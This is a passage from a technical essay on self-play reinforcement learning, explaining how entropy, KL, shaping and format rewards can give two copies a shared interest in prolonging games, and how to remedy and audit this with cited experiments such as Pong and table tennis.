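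If both seats always receive the same bonus, cross-subtraction removes it. This is right for a draw bonus but defeats the purpose of a curiosity bonus. If both seats see the same screen and share a predictor, their novelty rewards cancel and the bonus gives neither a reason to explore. If they see different things, each gains by keeping its opponent in familiar states.

With language models, subtracting the opponent's format reward would also let a seat gain by confusing its opponent into breaking the format. Subtracting the opponent's KL penalty would directly reward a seat for drawing the other copy away from the reference model, even if the answers were good. This is especially awkward when one network plays both seats, because the penalty is meant to keep that network near the reference.

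Cross-subtraction can also fail because of bookkeeping. Training code often stores a seat's rewards only for its own turns, so it has to apply the subtraction from the opponent's turn to one of the seat's stored steps. After the last move of the game, the other seat has no further turn, so the code can easily omit the subtraction. If the code discounts a term and its matching subtraction by different amounts, they don't fully cancel.

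### Weighting by a seat's own choices

The opponent's influence on an entropy bonus disappears if the weight of each position depends only on the seat's own choices:

bᵢ = α Σₛ ρᵢ(s) H(πᵢ(· | s))

Here ρᵢ(s) is the product of the probabilities that seat i gave to its own moves on the way to s. If those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.2, the weight is 0.1, regardless of how likely the opponent's moves were. With this weight, the bonus is an own-policy term.

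Researchers who compute equilibria call this dilated entropy. *Bandit Linear Optimization for Sequential Decision Making and Extensive-Form Games* (2021) traces it to Hoda and colleagues (2010). *Optimistic Regret Minimization for Extensive-Form Games via Dilated Distance-Generating Functions* (2019) gives the general form, in which any suitable function can replace entropy at each decision. The weights come from a standard description of strategies. *The Power of Regularization in Solving Extensive-Form Games* (2022) explains that this description counts only the uncertainty from one player's own moves.

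In the endgame, dilated entropy doesn't persuade seat 0 to finish. To keep the sum small, suppose that neither seat can see which harmless moves the other has made, so each has 50 decisions whatever the other does. The payoffs are:

| Seat 0's choice | Seat 0 | Seat 1 |
|---|---|---|
| End the game now | 0.5 | −0.5 + 0.693 = 0.193 |
| Play on | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Seat 1 now gets its bonus either way, because its weights don't depend on seat 0's choice. But seat 0 still gets its bonus only by playing on, which remains 0.193 better than ending the game. Both seats do better if the game continues, as in other games with own-policy terms. Dilated entropy guarantees that neither seat can change the other's bonus, but a seat can still give up a likely win for a bonus of its own.

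If the seats can see each other's moves, the bonus becomes enormous. The sum includes every position that seat 0's moves allow, without giving less weight to those that follow unlikely replies. If seat 1 has four replies each time, the number of positions quadruples with every turn, and the bonus for 50 moves exceeds 10²⁷. The weight α would have to be tiny, or smaller at later positions.

A related theoretical difficulty is that, according to *Better Regularization for Sequential Decision Spaces* (2021), the dilated regularisers developed until then depended exponentially on the depth of the decision tree. *On the Optimality of Dilated Entropy and Lower Bounds for Online Learning* (2024) later showed that entropy with an extra weight of 1 at every decision has strong mathematical properties under a suitable measure of distance between strategies. This helps algorithms that work through the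 whole tree, but it doesn't make the term easy to estimate from sampled games.

A position appears in sampled games only as often as both players reach it. To recover the right weights, the code has to divide the term by the probability of the opponent's moves and the chance events that led there, as in the 2020 proof by Perolat and colleagues. If the opponent allows a position once in 1,000 games, the term is 1,000 times larger in that game. If the opponent has replied 50 times, choosing uniformly at random among four moves each time, the factor is about 10³⁰. Perolat and colleagues therefore consider the cross-subtracted reward better suited to learning from samples. The divided version has the advantage of covering some games with more than two players.

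Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, avoid the division by combining both ideas. Their regulariser depends on both players' strategies, and the two players' terms enter the payoff with opposite signs, so the game is zero-sum. They can then estimate everything from ordinary sampled games. They prove that at least one of the policies produced during training comes close to the regularised equilibrium, but not that the last one does. The method requires some forced exploration and a learning rate that is higher for later moves.

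### Potential-based shaping

Intermediate rewards can leave the sum unchanged if a seat pays them back before the game is over. Choose a function Φ, called the potential, that gives each state a number, such as an estimate of how well a seat stands. The shaping reward for moving from state sₜ to sₜ₊₁ is

Fₜ = γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

Over a game of T steps, the discounted rewards add up to

Σₜ γᵗFₜ = [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

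The intermediate potentials cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero at the end of every game, only −Φ(s₀) remains. No player can change the starting state, so each seat's return shifts by a constant and the best responses stay the same. The two seats can use unrelated potentials, because each seat's shaping terms sum to a constant separately.

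In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that potential-based shaping preserves a single learner's optimal policies. They also showed that no other form of state-based shaping does so in every environment. In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) extended the result to games, proving that the shaping preserves the Nash equilibria. In their experiments, it changed how the agents explored and therefore which policies they settled on. If a game has several equilibria, potential-based shaping may therefore affect which one training finds.

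Suppose a designer encourages quiet endgame positions by giving them a potential of 0.693. With γ = 1, seat 0 gains 0.693 when it plays on and loses 0.693 when the draw ends the game. These cancel, so playing on is worth 0 and seat 0 ends the game. For the same reason, potential-based shaping can't replace an entropy bonus. The potential depends only on the state, so the total shaping reward never favors a policy for being random. The benefit of shaping is faster learning, though a poor potential can slow it down.

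The cancellation requires, among other things, that the potential be zero when the game ends. Otherwise each seat keeps γᵀΦ(s_T). If a seat's potential is 0.02 for each of its remaining pieces and γ = 1, a quiet draw that leaves both sides with 10 pieces gives each seat 0.2, the same as the draw bonus that made peaceful play an equilibrium. The code therefore has to set the potential to zero at every ending, including draws.

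Time limits make this easy to get wrong because code often treats a game that reaches its limit as interrupted instead of finished, and leaves the last potential in place. If the limit is a rule of the game, as in the running example, the potential must be set to zero there. If the limit exists only to make data collection easier, the code should add the value network's estimate of the remaining return, which offsets the leftover potential once the network has learned the shaped rewards.

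The discount factor in the shaping reward must also match the one in training. If Fₜ uses a factor of 1 while training uses 0.99, each step adds a net reward equal to 1% of the current potential. If both players' potentials are positive, both players again benefit from longer games.

### Annealing and centring

An engineer can also accept the general-sum game for a while and reduce the weight during training. With a linear schedule, the weight after k of K steps is

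αₖ = α₀ (1 − k/K)

Seat 0 prefers to end the endgame once the weight is below 0.5 / (50 × ln 4), or about 0.0072. If the weight starts at 0.01, it falls below this threshold after 28% of the schedule. If it starts at 0.2, the upper end of the range that worked best in the loss, it does so only after 96%, so the policy would spend nearly all of its training learning to draw and have little time to learn to win.

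Bansal and colleagues' wrestlers trained without movement rewards for about the last 85–90% of training. Entropy is harder to remove completely, because it also keeps self-play stable. Perolat and colleagues lowered the entropy weight η exponentially from 1 to various final values in Leduc, a simplified form of poker. A final value of 0.05 worked best, with a combined exploitability of 0.10. An earlier self-play method had reached 0.12, and the other algorithms in a standard software library did no better than 0.2. Training sometimes diverged at low final values.

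Sokota and colleagues explain that they made their Stratego agent's updates smaller as they weakened its regularisation because keeping the two in proportion damps the cycles that hidden information causes. Large updates early in training allow quick progress, and weak regularisation at the end avoids compromising the policy. An annealing schedule that lowers only the entropy weight may therefore bring the cycles back.

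If some regularisation has to remain, engineers can remove part of its effect afterwards. DeepNash's policy gave every legal action at least a small probability, which caused occasional blunders. Its designers trained it further with the least likely actions removed, and filtered out more of them during play. This makes the policy less random, but it can't correct a policy that learned to draw positions it could have won.

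Centring, the correction in SACZero, subtracts a running average from the bonus:

bonus per move = α [ H(π(· | s)) − H̄ ]

where H̄ is the average entropy in recent training. An average of 0.9 was enough to make seat 0 end the game. The correction grows stronger if truces become common, because quiet positions raise the average. At H̄ = 1.3, 50 random moves earn only 0.043.

Centring does not change the incentive to prefer one game over another of equal length. Over 50 moves, each seat earns 0.593 more from a quiet game with an entropy of 1.386 per move than from a sharp one with 0.2, whatever average is subtracted.

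### Choosing a remedy

The following table compares the remedies in the endgame, where ending the game is worth 0.5 to seat 0.

| Remedy | Value to seat 0 of playing on | Seat 0's choice | Incentive that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with entropy in the return | 0.693 | Plays on | Both seats prolong quiet games |
| Entropy in the loss | 0 | Ends the game | None in the returns |
| Cross-subtraction | 0 | Ends the game | Restricting the opponent's choices |
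| Own-choice weights | 0.693 | Plays on | Giving up results for one's own bonus |
| Potential for quiet positions, in place of entropy | 0 | Ends the game | None, if the final potential is zero |
| Annealing, at a weight of 0.005 | 0.347 | Ends the game | Smaller joint gains until the weight is zero |
| Centring, at an average of 0.9 | 0.243 | Ends the game | Steering toward quiet positions |

Putting the entropy bonus in the loss is the sensible default because it is simple and worked well in both Generals.io and Stratego. Cross-subtraction makes sense for work that uses regularised Nash dynamics or needs the theorems for regularised zero-sum games. Weighting by a seat's own choices is mainly useful in games small enough for an algorithm to work through the whole tree. Theoretical support for regularised policy updates is also growing. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable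 and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Ota, Osa and colleagues, 2026) combines entropy with a KL term and proves convergence results for one-move games and games of finite length. Its agent learned more efficiently than existing methods on five board games, including Go and Othello.

A KL penalty can stay in the return if the seats answer the same prompt separately. In a conversation, it is safer to put the penalty in the loss, using an estimator whose gradient is useful there. A compromise is to keep the penalty in the return but sum it only to the end of the current message. Early words in a message then get credit for keeping the rest of that message close to the reference, but a debater gains nothing by steering the next four messages toward a familiar topic. In the earlier debate example, the technical opening would again be better by 0.1.

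For progress rewards, potential-based shaping is the better choice when a reasonable estimate of the position is available. Its rewards cancel out over a full game, so players can't come to value material above winning. Cross-subtraction is easier to add to an existing list of rewards, as OpenAI Five's developers did with gold and towers, but a large enough lead in gold can still be worth more than a win. In team games, the subtraction should apply between the two sides and leave rewards within each team shared.

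Curiosity bonuses are best annealed, since cross-subtraction may cancel them. Cross-subtraction also cancels a per-turn penalty applied equally to both players, so an engineer might as well remove the penalty and limit the game's length by rule.

Small terms may not need a remedy. Suppose an added term can change each seat's payoff by at most B over a whole game. At an equilibrium of the game with the term, no seat can improve its outcome reward by more than B by changing its policy, because a larger gain would outweigh any loss from the term. If the outcome rewards have a constant sum, the combined exploitability is therefore at most 2B. A format reward worth up to 0.02 per game adds at most 0.04. The entropy bonus in the endgame can add 0.693 to each seat's payoff, so the bound is 1.386, which guarantees very little.

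The size of B doesn't matter if the designers want the shared gain. Hanabi players are supposed to cooperate, and Sokota and colleagues set new records in it with the same general techniques that they used for Stratego. The designers of the drone race wanted both racers to finish the course, and Language Self-Play aimed for meaningful questions. Designers who don't restore the constant sum should still limit the total reward the term can add in a long game, or the copies may learn to collect it instead of playing.

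## Checking a training run for shared gains

Win rate, the figure most often reported for self-play runs, can't show whether the copies have found a common interest. If two identical copies alternate seats and a draw counts as half a win, symmetry gives each copy half the points whether they fight every game to the end or draw every game.

Liu and colleagues tested SPIRAL's model against the copy of itself from 16 training steps earlier. The newer model won 52.3% of games at step 16, 51.7% at step 128 and 50.9% at step 384. SPIRAL adds no bonus to the game's result, so its copies had no extra reward to share, but copies that had learned to draw for a bonus could produce the same figures. Over the same steps, a model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, went from winning 0% of its games against it to winning 62.5%. Testing against an outside opponent reveals progress, but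 a good score doesn't rule out a truce between copies, because a policy can leave a peaceful opponent alone and still beat one that attacks.

### Splitting the total return

The most useful log records the outcome reward and each added term separately for every seat in every game, along with the sum of each across seats. These should be the rewards before the code subtracts baselines or divides by a standard deviation. The outcome rewards should add up to the same number in every game. If they don't, either the code has a bug or the scoring was never constant-sum, as in the sumo contest where both robots were penalized 1,000 for a draw. Once the outcome total is confirmed to be constant, any change in the overall total comes from the added terms, and the separate sums show which one.

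Separate figures for each seat matter most when the seats have different jobs. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) logged entropy separately for the two roles of a language model that writes coding problems and solves them. Overall entropy fell during training, but it stayed higher when the model was writing problems than when it was solving them, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

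For a term that accrues at every move, the log should also include the number of moves and the average per move. An entropy bonus summed over a game can double because the game lasts twice as long or because each move is twice as random. Terms in the loss should also be logged, but not included in the total.

A rising total is a reason to look further, but you can't tell from the log alone whether the rise comes from own-policy terms or from two copies steering a long game toward quiet positions.

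### Game length, draws and concessions

Joint gains usually change how games end, so the log should count moves, draws, time-outs and resignations. Time-outs need their own column because they can hide a bookkeeping error, such as a shaping potential that the code never reset to zero.

Early resignations are easier to interpret than long games. If only the result counts, a player with any chance of winning gains nothing by resigning. When copies trained with a KL penalty or a per-turn penalty start to resign positions they sometimes win, that term is the first cause to check. For long games, the auditor should check whether the winning player is prolonging them. Judging who is winning requires an evaluator that the term hasn't influenced, such as a policy from a run without it.

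### What Pong shows about rally length

A 2015 experiment gives some idea of how strong a common interest must be before it noticeably affects the length of play. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues trained two separate networks to play Pong against each other from the screen image. Each network learned only from its own reward, whereas in the curiosity experiment one network moved both paddles. The player who lost the ball received −1, and the player who scored received ρ. The researchers tried nine values of ρ between −1 and 1.

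The two rewards add up to ρ − 1, so the game is zero-sum only at ρ = 1. For other values, one can split each reward into a contest and a charge that both players pay:

scorer: ρ = (1 + ρ)/2 − (1 − ρ)/2

other player: −1 = −(1 + ρ)/2 − (1 − ρ)/2

Here (1 + ρ)/2 is the stake, which one player wins and the other loses, and (1 − ρ)/2 is the penalty each player receives whenever a point ends. Lowering ρ therefore shrinks the stake and increases the penalty for letting the ball go out of play.

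Training lasted 50 epochs of 250,000 steps. The share of random actions fell from 100% to 5% over the first million steps. Tampuu and colleagues then had each pair play ten games to 21 points, with 1% random actions. They counted how often the ball hit a paddle before someone scored, how often it hit a wall between paddles, and how many frames passed before the player who had just scored served again.

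| ρ | Charge divided by stake | Paddle-bounces per point | Wall-bounces per paddle-bounce | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.15 ± 1.01 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 0.14 | 7.58 ± 0.71 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 6.93 ± 0.49 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 4.49 ± 0.43 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 1 | 4.31 ± 0.25 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 1.67 | 5.21 ± 0.36 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 3 | 6.20 ± 0.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
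| −0.75 | 7 | 409.50 ± 535.24 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | No stake | 654.66 ± 542.67 | 0.01 | 393 |

Rally length was a late and unreliable sign of common interest. It fell when the charge first became substantial, and it rose above its zero-sum level only when the charge was seven times the stake. An auditor who watched only rally length would have missed the common interest at ρ = −0.5, where the charge was already three times the stake. The fall may be partly chance, since the spreads cover variation across repeated games, not across repeated training runs.

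Serving time changed much earlier, more than doubling by ρ = 0.25. At ρ = 0 and below, the players served only when a random action made them, which takes about 400 frames. Not serving lets both players avoid the penalty and needs no skill, while a long rally needs two players who can keep the ball in play. The easiest way to collect a joint gain is likely to appear first, so the log should include delays and passes as well as the length of play.

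The average also hides the difference between two kinds of game. At ρ = −0.75 and −1, the players sometimes settled at the top edge of the screen and passed the ball horizontally, which could go on indefinitely. Other rallies ended normally. A histogram of game lengths would show a new group of very long games before the average moved much.

At ρ = 1, the game in this experiment is zero-sum, so two equal players should each expect a return of about zero. In most situations, however, both networks predicted about 0.5. Q-learning, the algorithm used to train them, is known to overestimate returns in this way. Adding up predicted returns instead of actual ones would therefore have wrongly shown a large joint gain.

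Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017) published a journal version under the same title, in which they rescaled the rewards so that the learning signal was equally strong for every ρ. The pattern was similar, and rally length rose abruptly at ρ = −0.75. (The text prints 0.75, but the figure's caption indicates a missing minus sign.) No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment.

The closest later parallel is *Hierarchical Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Learning of Robot Table Tennis Through Self-Play* (2018), in which a simulated robot trained against a frozen copy of itself. With a reward for keeping the rally going, the two main versions of the robot averaged about eight and nine exchanges under a limit of ten, and 17.4 and 111.9 when the limit was raised to 1,000. With a reward of 1 for winning the rally, the averages under the ten-exchange limit fell to about 2.5 and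 1.

The competitive robots also received 0.1 for hitting the ball or landing it on the other side. If both rewards applied to every exchange, a full ten-exchange rally would have given each robot about 2, more than a quick win. The robots learned to win quickly anyway, in one version by sending the ball over the opponent's head. Players may never realise a joint gain that the reward formula allows, perhaps because a robot that keeps the rally going risks losing the point on the next stroke, so an auditor has to measure behaviour as well as inspect the formula.

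### Long games and better defence

Games also get longer when players improve. In the zero-sum version of Pong, players hardly ever hit the ball at first, but rallies grew to about seven bounces even though the players had no incentive to cooperate.

When games get longer, the style of play helps to separate better defence from a truce, because the attacks stop only in a truce. Competitive Pong players kept hitting angled shots off the walls, while cooperative ones almost stopped doing so. The cooperative table-tennis robot that averaged 111.9 exchanges hit slow, high balls that landed within easy reach of its partner.

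In language-model self-play, longer answers may mean that the questions are harder. Chae and colleagues took 800 problems from different stages of training and had both the trained model and the original model answer each one eight times. Later problems were harder and drew longer answers. The same method can detect a joint gain. If one copy has begun to write prompts that help the other avoid a KL or length penalty, the later prompts should be easier for the original model.

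Very short messages can also mislead, because they may come from unstable training rather than from two copies avoiding a length penalty. In SPIRAL's runs without separate baselines, the model stopped writing out its reasoning even though there was no length penalty. The size of the gradient spiked erratically and then fell nearly to zero, which suggests that training was unstable.

### Replacing one seat

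To test whether a seat's bonus depends on its partner, the auditor keeps that seat's policy fixed, puts a different player in the other seat, and measures the bonus again without training. A pure own-policy term stays the same. If the bonus falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the other seat's behaviour accounted for 0.5 of the original bonus. The auditor can then tell whether a total rose through own-policy terms or coupled terms.

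Playing the policy against an unfamiliar opponent also helps show whether long games come from good defence. A good defender should still be hard to beat, so games should stay long. If they become short, their length probably depended on the partner's restraint. The best opponent is a policy of similar strength from a run that didn't include the term in the return. A much stronger player would break through a sound defence, and a much weaker one would lose quickly, so either could shorten the games for reasons unrelated to a truce. An older copy from the same run is easier to get, but it may already have learned the truce.

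Testing an agent against several unfamiliar opponents is better than testing it against one. Tampuu and colleagues compared two Pong networks, one trained competitively against another learner and one trained against the game's built-in opponent. The competitively trained network beat the other by an average of 21–2. It also beat three of four versions of a hand-written opponent and lost narrowly to the fastest, while the other network lost to all four. The other network had learned to exploit a weakness in the built-in opponent that these opponents didn't share.

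The replacement has to play in each seat, because the seats may be unequal. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) reports that the player on the right in its version of two-player Pong has an advantage because that player always serves.

Freezing one seat during training changes the amount of training as well as the incentives, so a fair comparison has to match the number of updates. Chae and colleagues found that entropy stayed higher when their smaller model received no updates for writing problems. They think this is because normal training updates the shared network for both roles, which speeds up the loss of entropy.

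### Retraining without the term

A changed bonus shows that the seats influence each other, but not that training rewards this influence. To test whether it does, the auditor starts three short runs from the same checkpoint. The first continues unchanged, the second drops the suspected term from the return, and the third keeps the term but also subtracts each seat's term from the other seat's return.

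Removing an own-policy term can change how a seat plays, but cross-subtracting it leaves each seat's expected update unchanged. If games get shorter when the term is removed but not when it is cross-subtracted, the likely cause is each seat's response to its own bonus. If they get shorter in both runs, the joint gain was probably making them longer. Cross-subtraction can also introduce a new incentive to restrict the opponent, so the run without the term is also needed.

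These runs can miss a truce that the players almost never break. In the endgame with entropy in the return, seat 0 ends the game about four times in a billion. A short run would never sample that move, so the policy could not learn that it had become the better choice. Starting another set of runs from a checkpoint saved before the total began to rise avoids this problem.

### Measuring exploitability

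Exploitability measures how much the added terms have harmed play, provided it is calculated from the outcome reward alone. Maidment and colleagues computed it exactly for games such as Kuhn poker. For the versions in which players had to walk across a grid, they calculated how often a policy would reach each square, then treated those frequencies as a mixed strategy in the small game without the grid.

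An auditor checking a large game can train on a reduced version, but per-move bonuses add up to less in a shorter game. If the bonus weight stays the same, the reduced version could have no truce even though the full game does. The auditor should therefore adjust the weight so that the total bonus per game, relative to the reward for a win, is about the same in both versions.

If no reduced version is suitable, one can freeze the policy and train an opponent against it for the outcome reward alone. The opponent's gain is a lower bound on what the best opponent could gain. The table-tennis robots trained this way against their frozen predecessors, except that their reward also included the small bonuses. Early in one competitive run, the learner's average reward was already close to 1.

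High exploitability doesn't identify the cause, since own-policy terms can produce it too, as the entropy bonus did in the two-by-two matrix game.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Two copies of a language model play a long board game scored +1, 0 or −1. The return also includes an entropy bonus on each move choice, weighted 0.01, and up to 0.10 per game for using the required format. The stranger is an opponent from another run of the same length, with the entropy bonus in the loss. The last column describes the audited policy in games against the stranger.

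| Average per game | Copies, step 10,000 | Copies, step 40,000 | Step 40,000 against the stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, counting draws as half | 50.3% | 49.8% | 41% |
| Outcome rewards of both seats | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves per seat | 40 | 90 | 52 |
| Entropy per move | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Entropy bonus per seat | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| Format reward per seat | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Draws | 12% | 58% | 21% |

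The score between copies barely changes, but the two seats' combined return rises from 0.52 to 1.82, with 1.22 of the increase coming from the entropy bonus. Longer games alone would have raised each seat's entropy bonus to only 0.45, so the moves have also become more random. In the stranger's evaluation, seats with at least a 75% chance of winning now draw 37% of such games, up from 4%.

Against the stranger, the format reward stays at 0.10, as an own-policy term should, while the entropy bonus drops by 0.52. But the stranger is the stronger player, so it might be breaking through a good defence. The auditor therefore tests the policy against an earlier checkpoint of the stranger, and the policy scores 52%. Games still last only 55 moves, so good defence is unlikely to explain the 90-move games.

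Next come four short runs from step 20,000, before most games ended in draws:

| Change to the return | Moves per seat | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 44% |
| Entropy bonus removed | 43 | 14% |
| Entropy bonus cross-subtracted | 47 | 17% |
| Format reward cross-subtracted | 75 | 43% |

Removing the entropy bonus has nearly the same effect as cross-subtracting it, so the long games depend on a gain that the two seats share. Cross-subtracting the format reward makes no real difference. An opponent trained only to win averages 0.46 against the frozen step-40,000 policy and, after the same amount of training, 0.21 against the stranger.

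The diagnosis is that the entropy bonus in the return rewards both players for prolonging quiet games, which has weakened their play. The engineer can move the bonus to the loss and leave the format reward unchanged. If games against both unfamiliar opponents had also lasted about 90 moves, and the four runs had stayed close together, better defence would have been the more likely explanation for the game length, and the reward would have needed no change.
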